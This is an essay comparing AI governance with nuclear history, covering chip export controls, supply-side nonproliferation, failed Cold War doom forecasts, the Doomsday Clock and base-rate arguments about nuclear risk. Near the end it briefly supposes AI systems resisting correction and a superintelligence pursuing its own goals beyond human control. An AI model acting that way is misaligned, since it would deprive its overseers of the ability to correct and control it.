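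Advanced chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment in one respect, at least for now, because they have fewer suppliers. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* cites a count of between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each type of dual-use equipment on the nuclear suppliers' control list. Horowitz and Kahn expect the chip monopolies to be temporary, because China has every incentive to catch up. Without ASML's best machines, Chinese factories still make an older generation of chip. Huang says this hardly matters, because Nvidia chips of roughly that standard trained most of the models in use in April 2026.

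A single AI chip is easy to hide. It gives off no radiation, so the detectors that ports use for nuclear material cannot find it. Large numbers of chips are hard to hide because they use so much power. 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts, while a centrifuge plant able to make enough uranium for a bomb each year can run on less than one. A secret data centre of that size would therefore be easier to find than a secret enrichment plant, though finding it would not reveal what its owners were computing.

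Unlike uranium, a chip can also report its location. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests sending it signals from several known places and timing the replies. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds must come from within 300 kilometres. A chip found to be in the wrong country could then shut itself down. Smugglers would try to defeat such a system, and the paper claims only that fewer stolen chips would work.

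The comparison is weakest on civilian uses. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to about 3 to 5 per cent, and there is little peaceful demand for uranium enriched to 90 per cent. A supplier can therefore sell a country reactor fuel while refusing it the means to make bomb material. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, write that the United States pursues such arrangements with nearly 50 countries. They see no such dividing line in AI, since a system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

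The nearest AI equivalent to supplying reactor fuel is renting out chips in a data centre, but the owner has to know who the customer is and what they are doing. In November 2026 the Trump administration also restricted remote access to advanced chips, according to *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says* (2026). Being unable to buy bomb-grade uranium does very little harm to a country's economy, but being unable to buy or rent advanced chips does a great deal, so the country has a much stronger motive to smuggle chips or make its own.

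### The amount needed keeps falling

The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for a bomb. That figure has stayed the same for decades because the physics does not change, whereas the compute needed to reach a given level of AI performance keeps falling as developers find better methods.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If the uranium needed for a bomb fell at that rate, a requirement of 25 kilograms would drop to about 9 after one year and about 3 after two.

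Meanwhile, the compute used for notable models doubled about every six months. Building the best model therefore became more expensive, even as matching any particular model became cheaper.

Chip controls can keep a country behind the leaders, but they cannot hold it below a fixed level of ability for long. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* similarly concedes that such controls may only delay people's access to a capability, and suggests that society should use that time to prepare.

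The delay may also be short. Klyman and Piliero noted in 2024 that people could already download many models just one generation behind the best. Huang says China contributes more of these open models than any other country. Horowitz and Kahn add that if such models are good enough for most business, criminal and core military uses, governments will have far less reason to stockpile restricted chips.

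Downloadable models weaken the comparison more than smuggled chips do. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, but running one copy may take only a few dozen. Once a developer publishes a trained model, its users can skip training, the stage that chip controls were supposed to block. Nothing like this happened with nuclear weapons, because a bomb design is of little use without the nuclear material.

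Supporters of the controls can still point out that nobody knows how far ahead China would be if it had been able to buy every chip it wanted, and that even a short delay can be useful. Patel's example was Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that Anthropic first gave it only to selected companies, so they could repair their systems. He added that a country with more chips can run a million copies of an AI hacker instead of a thousand. These are good arguments for a delay, but they give little support to the hope that chip controls could keep dangerous AI rare, as controls on uranium have helped keep nuclear weapons rare.

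### How nuclear supply controls worked

Nuclear suppliers organised themselves only after a customer had tested a bomb. In May 1974 India set off a nuclear explosion with plutonium from a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor and the United States its heavy water. India had promised to use both for peaceful purposes, and it called the explosion peaceful. Seven exporting countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the next year and published common rules in 1978. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, as they became known, now has 48 members. It extended its rules to dual-use equipment only in 1992, after inspectors had discovered how much Iraq had bought on the open market.

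By then A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had shown how to get around the rules. In the early 1970s he worked for a Dutch company involved in enriching uranium, and he took home centrifuge designs and a list of suppliers. Pakistan then bought what it needed part by part from European companies, and the parts were often not on any control list. It tested nuclear bombs in 1998. From the late 1980s Khan's network also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, using a factory in Malaysia and middlemen in Dubai. American and British intelligence agencies exposed the network in 2003, when they arranged for a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya to be diverted and searched.

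Libya had by then spent years and a great deal of money without getting an enrichment plant to work. It had designs and parts but too few people with the skill to use them. This is the best evidence that controls on nuclear technology can slow a country down even when some of the technology gets through. It applies poorly to a model that anyone can download, and to China, which has many skilled AI researchers.

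North Korea relied less on Khan for its first bombs. It made the plutonium for them in a reactor it built itself, based on an old British design that needs no enriched uranium. Export controls could do little about a country that had its own ore and engineers and was willing to accept poverty. Huang described the same limit in his remark about chips that the Chinese can make themselves.

The chip trade already has middlemen. Huang used to say with certainty that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026). On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting chips.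 In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang says he did not believe it was doing so and that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains why the leaks are unsurprising. Export controls work as intended only if officials can check what buyers do with the chips, notice when a third country passes them on, and stop banned users from renting equivalent computing power online, but the controls themselves give officials no way to do any of this.

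Small numbers of chips are the hardest to police. In *‘You don’t make Uncrustables’*, Gioino (2026) cites a CNBC report that a Chinese satellite company used 16 Nvidia chips to train a model that identifies aircraft and ships in satellite images. Iran's Revolutionary Guard bought one of the company's satellites and, according to leaked Iranian records, used it to watch American bases around the time of Iranian attacks in March 2026. China's foreign ministry has called the satellite story untrue, and the company may have bought the chips before the United States restricted that type in 2023. Sixteen chips fit into two servers, and no licensing system could track every pair of servers in the world.

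Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, calls the chip controls of October 2022 the beginnings of a "de facto non-proliferation regime". *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes mainly to keep chips from terrorists and other rogue actors, with the hope that China will guard its own stock for the same reason. Belfield's description fits that plan but not Amodei's, which is to keep chips from China itself. The Nuclear Suppliers Group worked as well as it did partly because both superpowers belonged to it and wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. A closer precedent for Amodei's policy is CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc for most of the Cold War. Its narrower purpose was to preserve a lead over a rival that already had the bomb.

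### Kennedy's forecast and the nine nuclear states

On 21 March 1963, President Kennedy told reporters he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970, up from four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. Gard (2012) notes in *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* that Kennedy went on to mention a possible 25 during the 1970s. There were six by 1970, and there are nine now, not counting South Africa, which gave up its bombs.

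Realtime1960s' *Following are some highlights from President Kennedy’s news conference this evening* shows that Kennedy was describing what might happen without a ban on nuclear tests. The partial test ban came that August, so his forecast may have failed partly because people acted on the warning.

His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made a more detailed prediction, quoted in Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, that eight more countries might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel did by then, though India and South Africa followed later. He also expected many others to follow once the cost had fallen "by a factor of two to five times". McNamara was roughly right about which countries could build a bomb, but he overestimated how many would choose to.

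Supply controls cannot explain much of the shortfall by 1975, because the suppliers first met that year. Alliances explain more of it. West Germany and Japan could rely on American protection, and in the 1970s the United States used South Korea's and Taiwan's dependence on it to make them stop work on weapons. Cost mattered in Sweden, where military planners saw that a bomb would take money from ordinary forces. The NPT reassured governments that their neighbours would not build a bomb either, though its effect is hard to measure because many of the countries that signed had never wanted one. By most counts, only about thirty countries have ever seriously considered building one. Scholars still disagree about how much each cause mattered, but the early record suggests that low demand limited the spread of weapons more than restricted supply did.

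This makes the result harder to repeat with chips. Most governments could decide they were safer and richer without a bomb, but hardly any will decide the same about AI. An American promise of protection was a fair substitute for having a bomb. The equivalent for AI would be dependable access to American models and data centres, which Washington would have to offer while also restricting what it sells.

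Belfield proposes letting countries buy as many advanced chips as they like if they make a verifiable commitment to use them safely and keep to it. That would give governments a reason to cooperate instead of smuggling. China would have less reason than most to accept, because it would be opening its data centres to inspection in return for chips it is learning to make itself.

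## The argument that AI doom repeats a failed nuclear doom

Kennedy's fear of a world with 25 nuclear powers was one of many Cold War predictions that did not come true. Others predicted nuclear war, and some skeptics now expect warnings about AI to prove wrong too. James Lewis and Ben Landau-Taylor have both argued this at length, but they disagree about whether people were right to fear nuclear war.

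### Lewis's list of false panics

Lewis apparently wrote his essay for CSIS in 2023, since he counts three years of deaths from Covid-19. He begins with predicted catastrophes that never came. In 1964 the New Republic announced an age of famine, and in the early 1970s other writers thought the earth could not support 4 billion people. It now supports 8 billion, and Lewis says the age of famine turned out to be an age of obesity. He treats warnings about AI as another case of the same kind. He sees no need to ask whether the people who give these warnings are right, "since they are not", and asks instead why they give them.

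He blames nuclear war first. Missiles could reach their targets in less than 40 minutes, and films such as *On the Beach* and *Dr. Strangelove* taught audiences to fear uncontrolled science. He also blames a loss of faith in democratic government after the September 11 attacks and the 2008 financial crisis, and an internet where frightening stories draw the biggest audiences.

These causes may explain why people find an AI catastrophe easy to imagine, but people can believe something true for bad reasons. Lewis's own history also weakens his argument. He thinks nuclear war did threaten whole societies and that the danger shrank when governments dismantled warheads, so on his account, people who warned that a new technology could cause an existential catastrophe were right at least once.

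Lewis's pandemic example is also weaker than it looks. In 2019 a pundit predicted a pandemic with tens of millions of deaths in quick succession, and Lewis counts this as a false alarm because the official Covid-19 death toll is 7 million. But the World Health Organization estimated that nearly 15 million more people than usual died in 2020 and 2021 alone. The pundit somewhat overstated the deaths, but warned of a terrible pandemic just before one began and so was a better forecaster than most.

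### Landau-Taylor's life cycle

Landau-Taylor, writing in Palladium in April 2026, counts nuclear war among the failed predictions of doom. He traces the fear of technological apocalypse to the years after the First World War, when politicians and writers across the West expected new weapons to destroy civilisation. After 1945 people feared the explosive force of atomic bombs. Their fear shifted to radiation after Leo Szilard described in 1950 a bomb that could spread long-lasting radioactive cobalt, and to nuclear winter in the 1980s. Each time one reason for expecting the end was discredited, another replaced it, and he concludes that the public wants more apocalypses than actually occur.

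In his account, each popular apocalypse goes through much the same stages. Intellectuals notice something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and their reasoning is usually sound. Some of them then describe how it could happen within a decade or two, relying on assumptions that the careful ones admit are weaker. Activists, journalists and novelists pass the story on without the caveats. The public waits twenty or thirty years and loses interest, although nobody has refuted the original argument.

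Landau-Taylor accepts that a superhuman AI could in principle destroy humanity, but he objects to the step from "possible" to "soon". Ajeya Cotra based her long 2020 forecast of AI progress on a path she called "relatively unrealistic", which she chose because it was simpler to analyse. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, later needed a clarification that 2027 was only its writers' single most likely year for human-level AI. The dates by which they thought it as likely as not to arrive ranged from 2028 to 2032. Landau-Taylor also gives no weight to surveys that ask AI researchers when superhuman AI will arrive, because he sees no reason to think that a large number of guesses is evidence about the event.

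Donald Trump used a cruder version of the argument on 21 September 2026, with climate change in place of nuclear war. In a post quoted in Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026), he claimed that the people who once said "We'll all be dead in twelve years" because of global warming are now saying the same about AI. They are mostly different people. Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of the AI companies did not become known for predicting climate disaster. The twelve-year figure comes from a 2018 report by the UN's climate panel, which said that emissions had to fall by almost half by 2030 to keep warming to 1.5 degrees. Some campaigners and politicians turned this into a countdown to the end of the world, which fits Landau-Taylor's third stage. Even that distorted prediction had not yet failed when Trump mocked it, because its deadline was 2030.

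Landau-Taylor is more careful than Trump. He says that each prediction should be judged on its technical merits, and that the long record of failures is a reason to demand a complete argument. But he treats the evidence on nuclear war less carefully. He says that nuclear winter models have held up badly, partly because smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 left the upper atmosphere sooner than the models predicted. The smoke did leave sooner, but it also rose from about 12 to 23 kilometres in two months as sunlight warmed it, and nuclear winter theory depends on smoke rising in this way. The predictions that have failed so far were about when nuclear war would come, while the claim that it would destroy civilisation is untested because nobody has ever fought a war with large nuclear arsenals.

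### Forecasts, conditional warnings and alarm

People made several kinds of claims about nuclear war. "There will be a nuclear war by 1970" is a forecast with a date, and it failed when 1970 passed without one. "If the arms race continues, there will be a war" is a conditional warning, which fails only if the arms race continues and no war follows. "We have never been so close to disaster" expresses alarm about the present, and historians can judge it by what they later learn about how close disaster was.

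The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who drafted the 1955 manifesto against war, made statements of all these kinds. His essay *The Future of Mankind* opens by predicting that one of three things would happen by the end of the century: the end of human life, a return to barbarism after a catastrophic loss of population, or a single world government with a monopoly of the major weapons. UnHerd dates the essay to 1950, though others sometimes date it to 1961. UnHerd also reproduces a post by the researcher Stefan Schubert, who called the prediction "quite wrong".

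Schubert is right. Russell did allow for "something quite unforeseeable", but the outcome was an armed stalemate between rival powers, which at least one writer had foreseen. In October 1945, George Orwell suggested that the bomb would probably end large wars and indefinitely prolong a "peace that is no peace".

Russell made a much shorter-term forecast during the Cuban missile crisis. In a press statement dated 22 October 1962, he told the public that "it seems likely that within a week you will all be dead" (quoted in Russell Archives, *BRACERS Record Detail for 64553*, 2014). Six days later Nikita Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the Soviet missiles. The forecast failed, although the danger that week was real and "likely" allowed for survival. By 24 October Russell had drafted a leaflet with the heading "You are to Die". According to Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 64562* (2001),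 it ended by saying that "only protest gives a hope of life". Because this made the warning conditional, people's survival could not refute it.

Russell made a better forecast in September, seven weeks before the crisis. In a statement reprinted in Seckel (1984), *Russell and the Cuban missile crisis*, he warned that if the Soviet Union sent arms and troops to Cuba, the Americans would be more likely to take warlike action and world war would be an imminent risk. The press and both governments ignored the statement. The Soviet Union sent missiles, and the United States blockaded the island. Anyone who counts Russell's failed October forecast against him should also credit him for this one.

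In *1967*, an untitled essay that the Russell Archives also publishes as *The Last Essay*, Russell wrote that modern weapons made it "practically certain that the next serious war will exterminate the human race". He presumably meant a war between the major nuclear powers, and there has not been one, so his warning is untested. He was wrong to add that all competent authorities agreed, since Herman Kahn and other strategists had argued for years that many people would survive. Near the end of the essay, he counts having "terrified" a few people with the facts about modern weapons among the small amount of good he had done. Landau-Taylor is right that some of those who warned about nuclear war meant to frighten people.

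The novelist and former civil servant C. P. Snow made a conditional prediction that is harder to judge. In *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, in December 1960, he told American scientists that they faced an "either-or". Governments could take some risk and accept limits on nuclear weapons, beginning with an agreement to stop tests, or the arms race would accelerate and other countries would join it. He called it a certainty that, without an agreement, China and several other states would have a stock of bombs within six years and "within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off".

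Quoted alone, Snow's last sentence is a dated forecast that failed in 1970. In context he has an excuse, because governments did agree to the partial test ban of 1963. But they kept testing underground, the world's stockpile nearly doubled during the decade, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Much of what Snow feared came true without the disaster he thought would certainly follow. He reasoned that if enough states had enough bombs, some would go off through "accident, or folly, or madness". That may well be right over a long enough period, but it gives no reason to expect an explosion within ten years, and assuming that it does is the leap Landau-Taylor complains about.

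Snow later predicted mass famine as well. TIME's *A State of Siege* (1968) reports a speech in which he said that many millions of people would starve before 2000, perhaps beginning within ten years, unless rich countries gave enormous aid and poor ones changed course. Famines did kill millions in the following decades, in Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ethiopia and elsewhere, but rich countries were never surrounded by the "sea of famine" he described.

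Some conditional warnings have been properly tested. James Franck's committee expected a surprise attack on Japan to lead to an arms race, and one followed, although Stalin had begun his own bomb programme before Hiroshima and might have raced anyway. A prediction by Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, was less accurate. In a 1932 speech that Landau-Taylor quotes at length, he spoke of the next war, when "European civilisation is wiped out, as it will be", mainly by aircraft. When war came seven years later, bombers wrecked many of Europe's cities, but European civilisation survived.

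Baldwin is Landau-Taylor's best example, because he was right that the weapon would be terrible but greatly overestimated what it could do. Russell may have made the same mistake about hydrogen bombs. But a single hydrogen bomb can release more energy than all the bombs dropped in the Second World War, so Europe's recovery after 1945 offers only limited reassurance about a war fought with hydrogen bombs.

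On a flight to Washington on 24 October 1962, the American chemist Harrison Brown wrote that people had never been so close to destruction on such a scale. "Midnight is upon us," he added, according to a Guardian article reposted in Slashdot's *Doomsday Clock Panel To Set Risk of Global Catastrophe*. He said only that war might come and that his editorial might never appear, so it would be unfair to call the editorial a failed prediction. Most historians now agree with him about how dangerous that week was.

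### The Doomsday Clock

Brown was alluding to the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has used since 1947 to show how close humanity is to catastrophe, represented by midnight. Landau-Taylor calls it perhaps the most notorious case of intellectuals lending their authority to a popular scare. He thinks its creators wanted to publicise an imminent nuclear apocalypse, and did so by turning scientists' "subjective feeling of doom into an annual media spectacle".

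He is right that the Clock is subjective. Martyl Langsdorf, the artist who designed the cover, chose the first setting, seven minutes to midnight, for its look rather than to express anyone's feelings about nuclear war. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Doomsday Clock Through Time* quotes her as saying that it "suited my eye". A board of experts now sets the hands each year after considering factors such as the number of nuclear weapons, the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere and what governments are doing about both. The board has no formula for turning these into minutes, and a minute doesn't represent a length of time or a probability. Scientific American's *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again* complains of "faux precision" and points out that the Clock does not measure anything.

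The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists did not set its Doomsday Clock every year during the Cold War. It moved the hands fourteen times between 1947 and the end of 1991, once after a gap of seven years. They stood at seven minutes to midnight throughout the two-week Cuban missile crisis. In January 2026, according to the Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the board moved them closer to midnight than ever before. The board now also considers climate change and other dangers, so the 2026 setting doesn't mean that nuclear war was more likely than in October 1962, and settings from different decades can't sensibly be compared.

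"Imminent" describes the warnings of some years better than others. After the first Soviet test in 1949, the editors wrote, "We do not advise Americans that doomsday is near", though they thought people had reason for deep alarm. By 1953, when both countries had tested hydrogen devices, the editors said it would take "only a few more swings of the pendulum" for atomic explosions to strike midnight for Western civilisation. They gave no date, but few readers can have thought they meant more than seventy years.

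In its answers to common questions, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists says that the Doomsday Clock "is not a forecasting tool" and compares its board to a doctor making a diagnosis. But a diagnosis usually implies something about what will happen to the patient, and the board has sometimes said what it expects. In 2015 and 2016 it called the probability of global catastrophe "very high". It gave no date or number, so the forecast can't be shown to be right or wrong. The Clock is best read as an expression of alarm by well-informed people.

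Landau-Taylor also says that in 2024 the Clock's board first cited the risk of AI destroying humanity. The board did report that year that some respected experts feared existential risks from AI and that others thought such claims distracted from more immediate threats, but it did not take a side. The AI section of the 2026 statement, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies*, opens with the growth of investment, the tendency of language models to make things up, and a "public debate about potential risks".

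### What the public expected

Famous statements are a poor guide to what the public believed. Pollsters asked Americans about 200 times between 1944 and the 1970s whether they expected another world war, and *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War* (Mueller, 1979) collects the answers. The share expecting war was among the highest at the end of November 1950, when China entered the Korean War. In a survey under way at the time, 73 per cent of people interviewed between 24 and 27 November expected a world war within ten years, and 37 per cent expected one within two. Among those interviewed over the next five days, the figures were 82 and 58 per cent.

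These forecasts failed, but Mueller warns against taking the percentages literally. In the mid-1940s, one polling company let people answer that there was "a fairly good chance to avoid" a big war. Given that option, fewer people expected a war within 25 or 30 years than expected one within ten years when simply asked whether it would happen. In late 1959, another company asked people to pick from a list the things that would happen in the next twenty years. Fewer picked an atomic war between Russia and America than normally said they expected a world war within five years. Many people who said they expected war may only have meant that it was a serious possibility.

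Most of those who expected a world war in the early 1950s did not expect the end of the world. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies and found that 68 per cent of Americans at that time thought the armed forces would protect them completely or at least prevent heavy damage. About 40 per cent in that decade rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor. Lyons, in *The Gallup Brain*, reports that that share had risen to 52 per cent a few months after the Cuban crisis, and by 1983 it was about 70 per cent. So when Americans were surest that war was coming, they thought it much more survivable than they did later.

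By the 1980s people expected annihilation if war came but were less sure that it would come. At the end of 1983, 52 per cent of Americans thought a world war within ten years was at least 50 per cent likely, and by 1989 that share had fallen to 29 per cent, according to *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (1993). TIME's *America's Fretful Mood* had found in late 1981 that 63 per cent saw a real chance of nuclear war somewhere in the world within five years. Yet Fiske concluded that the average person thought nuclear war fairly unlikely within ten years. The polls had covered different kinds of war and different periods, and their questions were worded differently. Fiske also cites local surveys in which people on average put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at a third in Pittsburgh and a half in Chicago.

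It is hard to say whether these later forecasts failed. If a person gave war an even chance and it didn't happen, that doesn't prove them wrong, just as one coin toss can't prove that a coin is weighted. Someone who was 20 in Pittsburgh in 1983 is now 63, so their lifetime forecast hasn't been settled yet.

The polls count against Landau-Taylor's life cycle. The historian Paul Boyer, in *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), describes Americans' relief in July 1963 after more than a decade of profound nuclear fear. Their government had agreed to the test ban that month, so they had not simply grown tired of waiting. In 1976, in the middle of a long thaw in the Cold War, 43 per cent still told pollsters that they expected a world war within ten years. Nuclear fear returned in force around 1980, faded again as the Cold War ended, and has since come back. In a recent YouGov poll, *Most Democrats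 and one-third of Republicans think it's likely the U.S. will*, 46 per cent of Americans think their country is likely to get into a nuclear war within ten years. Landau-Taylor mentions that popular fears of nuclear war persist, but this is hard to reconcile with his claim that most people lose interest after twenty or thirty years.

Mueller's explanation fits better. He compared the polls from 1947 to 1963 with the front page of the New York Times, which he used to measure how threatening or friendly each side had been. Expectations of war rose when there had been threats and troop movements in the previous two months, and fell when the Soviet Union had been conciliatory for several months. After he adjusted for the different periods pollsters asked about, these events and the Korean War explained about two-thirds of the remaining variation. The public was responding to the news, even though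 it was wrong about when war would come.

Landau-Taylor says people who believe in an apocalypse may stop saving for retirement. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* supports a mild version of this. In surveys from 1990, people who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving money, even after allowing for income, age and outlook. But Fiske found that most people seldom worried about nuclear war and did nothing about it.

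### Counting false alarms

Scott Alexander gives a general reply to people who argue from past panics on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He points out that people have also ignored real dangers, such as tobacco, lead in petrol and the tension in Europe before the First World War. To argue that AI is probably another false alarm, a skeptic would have to show that false alarms outnumber ignored dangers. Alexander thinks this may be impossible even in principle.

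How a skeptic finds the examples also matters. Alexander imagines someone who tries to prove that Russia will win its war with Ukraine by reporting that Russia has good tanks. If a hundred things matter in a war, each side is bound to be better at some of them, so anyone looking for a Russian advantage would find one. The report would be slightly stronger evidence if its author had chosen the subject at random. Similarly, the online thread that provoked Alexander described an old panic about coffee, but everyone already knew that at least one past panic had been groundless.

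Lewis's list has this fault. He includes only alarms that he considers false, yet one of them was a fairly good forecast of a pandemic. Landau-Taylor's method is better. He tries to cover every popular belief that industrial technology would destroy civilisation, and he names some that never caught on, such as the fear of self-replicating nanomachines that consume everything. But his result depends on how he describes the people he counts. People in the 1920s and 1930s who dreaded another great war were right that it would come and that it would be worse than the last, and he counts them as wrong only because he scores them on whether civilisation ended.

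The nuclear forecasts that people still quote are not a representative sample either. Russell's and Snow's are famous because they were so stark, while Orwell's better guess gets less attention. Nobody seems to have made a proper count, which would also need to include forecasts by experts who thought deterrence would hold and cases where officials wrongly called something safe. The few statements above can show what kinds of prediction went wrong, but they cannot provide a base rate.

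### Forecasts of human extinction

A skeptic can avoid most of Alexander's counterexamples by comparing AI warnings only with other predictions of human extinction. Tobacco and leaded petrol killed millions of people, but nobody warned that they would kill everyone. Every prediction that humanity would end by a date now past has failed.

Alexander answers that skeptics do not stick to this defence, since they also bring up overpopulation and global cooling, which few people expected to kill everyone. He adds that some prophecies of mass death have come true, and names the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS. The Black Death is an odd choice, because hardly anyone foresaw it. His point about inconsistency applies to many skeptics, but not to one who counts only forecasts of extinction.

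The better answer is that nobody would survive to record a correct forecast of extinction. If someone forecast extinction in each of a hundred worlds and the forecast came true in half of them, historians in the other fifty would all report that such forecasts had always failed. Historians in a hundred worlds that had never been in any danger would report the same thing, so people can't use the record to tell which kind of world they live in.

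The answer that nobody would survive to see a correct forecast come true applies only to forecasts that everyone will die. That includes the worst warnings about AI, but it protects fewer forecasts than safety advocates might like. Most experts think that a nuclear war would leave survivors, who would have known that the people who predicted war were right. In 1950, Russell forecast three possible outcomes, two of which left people alive, either in barbarism or under a world government. People in 2001 were living in neither condition, so his forecast was wrong, and a lack of surviving witnesses can't explain its failure.

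Even if one ignores the missing witnesses, Landau-Taylor's record is short. Before AI he has only about six popular apocalypses, even counting the fear of new weapons between the world wars. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a simple rule for estimating how likely something is from a small number of cases, when one knows nothing else about it:

(times it happened + 1) ÷ (number of cases + 2)

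The rule gives a probability of one in eight, or 12.5 per cent, after six cases without a disaster. That is a little higher than Toby Ord's estimate of the risk from AI this century. The figure is not a serious forecast, because it ignores other things people know about AI, but it shows how little six cases can prove. By the same rule, it would take 98 failed predictions of apocalypse to bring the estimate down to 1 per cent. A skeptic could easily reach that number by adding centuries of religious prophecies, but dates calculated from scripture have little in common with a computer scientist's worries about machines that already exist.

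### From nuclear forecasts to AI

Nuclear forecasts were least reliable about dates. Russell in 1950 and 1962, Snow in 1960 and most of the public at the end of 1950 all expected disaster too soon, and several were much too confident. AI warnings with near dates deserve suspicion for the same reason, including Jacob Coxon's about the end of this decade, although he hedged it with "could". The 2023 extinction statement gives no date, so the failure of dated forecasts is hardly evidence against it.

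Leaving out the date also causes a problem, because outsiders cannot tell a good warning from a bad one until it is too late to matter. Landau-Taylor observes that the most careful prophets speak only of possibilities, so that nobody can prove them wrong, and that Eliezer Yudkowsky deliberately does not say when superintelligence will arrive. Yudkowsky may simply be honest about what he does not know. Safety advocates could still help outsiders judge their warnings by saying what they expect to see first, such as AI systems resisting correction in ordinary use, and what would make them less worried if it failed to appear.

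Cold War forecasters were generally better at predicting the technology than what people would do with it. Snow expected China to take six years to get the bomb, and it took less than four. He and Russell were wrong about governments, which built the weapons but did not fire them. Whatever its cause, that restraint is somewhat relevant to the fear that governments will use AI to attack each other. It is much less relevant to the fear of losing control of AI, because a superintelligence pursuing its own goals would not need a government to order an attack.

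## What the years without nuclear war can show

The Soviet Union became the second state with nuclear weapons when it tested a bomb in August 1949. In the 77 years since, nuclear-armed states have not used these weapons on each other, and some people conclude that the danger was never very great. In *Dismissing Doomsday*, the historian DeGroot recalls asking his students when the world had come closest to nuclear war. Most years they named Cuba or another crisis, but one student insisted there had never been a nuclear crisis, because "no nation would ever be stupid enough to use them".

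DeGroot tells the story in a review of the fullest defence of that view, *Atomic Obsession* (Mueller, 2009). John Mueller, the political scientist who collected the Cold War polls on world war, argues that nuclear weapons have had little effect on history and were not needed to prevent a third world war. He thinks that they spread slowly because most leaders found them costly and useless, and that terrorists have a "vanishingly small" chance of getting one. He also argues that fear of the weapons has done more damage than the weapons themselves. He says that efforts to keep them from hostile governments have killed far more people than all nuclear explosions combined, and he is thinking mainly of Iraq.

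Some people who worry about AI find much of this persuasive. *Notes on Atomic Obsession (2009)*, which looks for lessons about governing powerful AI, agrees that nuclear weapons turned out to matter less than most people in the 1940s expected. But a weapon can have little effect on everyday politics and still kill hundreds of millions of people the one time somebody uses it. Mueller also gives reasons for thinking that leaders would not start such a war. Without those reasons, the number of years without nuclear war supports a much weaker conclusion.

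### What 77 quiet years rule out

Suppose the chance of nuclear war is the same every year. The chance of getting through 77 years without one is then:

(1 − yearly risk)^77

| Yearly risk | Chance of no war in 77 years | Chance of a war in an 85-year lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 8% |
| 1% | 46% | 57% |
| 3% | 10% | 92% |
| 10% | 0.03% | more than 99.9% |

The years without nuclear war are strong evidence against the most pessimistic forecasts. If the yearly risk had been 10 per cent, the chance of avoiding nuclear war until now would have been about one in 3,300. In 1960, C. P. Snow thought nuclear war was almost certain within a decade if the arms race continued. He and others who made similar forecasts were very probably wrong about the odds as well as the outcome.

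The same years are weak evidence for distinguishing an annual risk of 0.1 per cent from one of 1 per cent. The chance of no nuclear war over that period was 93 per cent at the lower risk and 46 per cent at the higher, only a twofold difference. Someone who thought the two risks equally plausible in 1949 should now give the lower one a probability of about two-thirds. Favouring it by twenty to one would take about 331 years without nuclear war, counted from 1949, or until 2280. The difference still matters to people alive now, because a child born today would have an 8 per cent chance of seeing a nuclear war in their lifetime at the lower risk and a 57 per cent chance at the higher.

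Statisticians often ask for the highest risk that the record does not make implausible. By convention, they look for the risk at which a run of peace this long would happen only one time in twenty:

(1 − yearly risk)^77 = 0.05, so yearly risk = 1 − 0.05^(1/77) ≈ 3.8%

An annual risk of nuclear war above 3.8 per cent is hard to reconcile with the years that have passed without one. Those years are consistent with any lower risk, including one high enough to make nuclear war likely within a lifetime.

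### What a constant risk hides

Nobody thinks the risk was the same every year. Martin Hellman, a cryptographer who has also studied nuclear risk, uses a constant rate only because he cannot predict when the next crisis will come. He estimates in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than a tenth of all the risk between 1955 and about 2021, although it made up only 0.13 per cent of the time. President Kennedy later put the odds of war during that crisis at between one in three and even.

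Suppose the risk was one in three in 1962 and 0.1 per cent in each of the other 76 years. The chance of surviving all 77 years is about 62 per cent, the same as for a steady annual risk of 0.6 per cent. But 0.6 per cent is six times too high for a quiet year and about fifty times too low for 1962. The average also doesn't show how likely another year as dangerous as 1962 is, which is what people most need to know.

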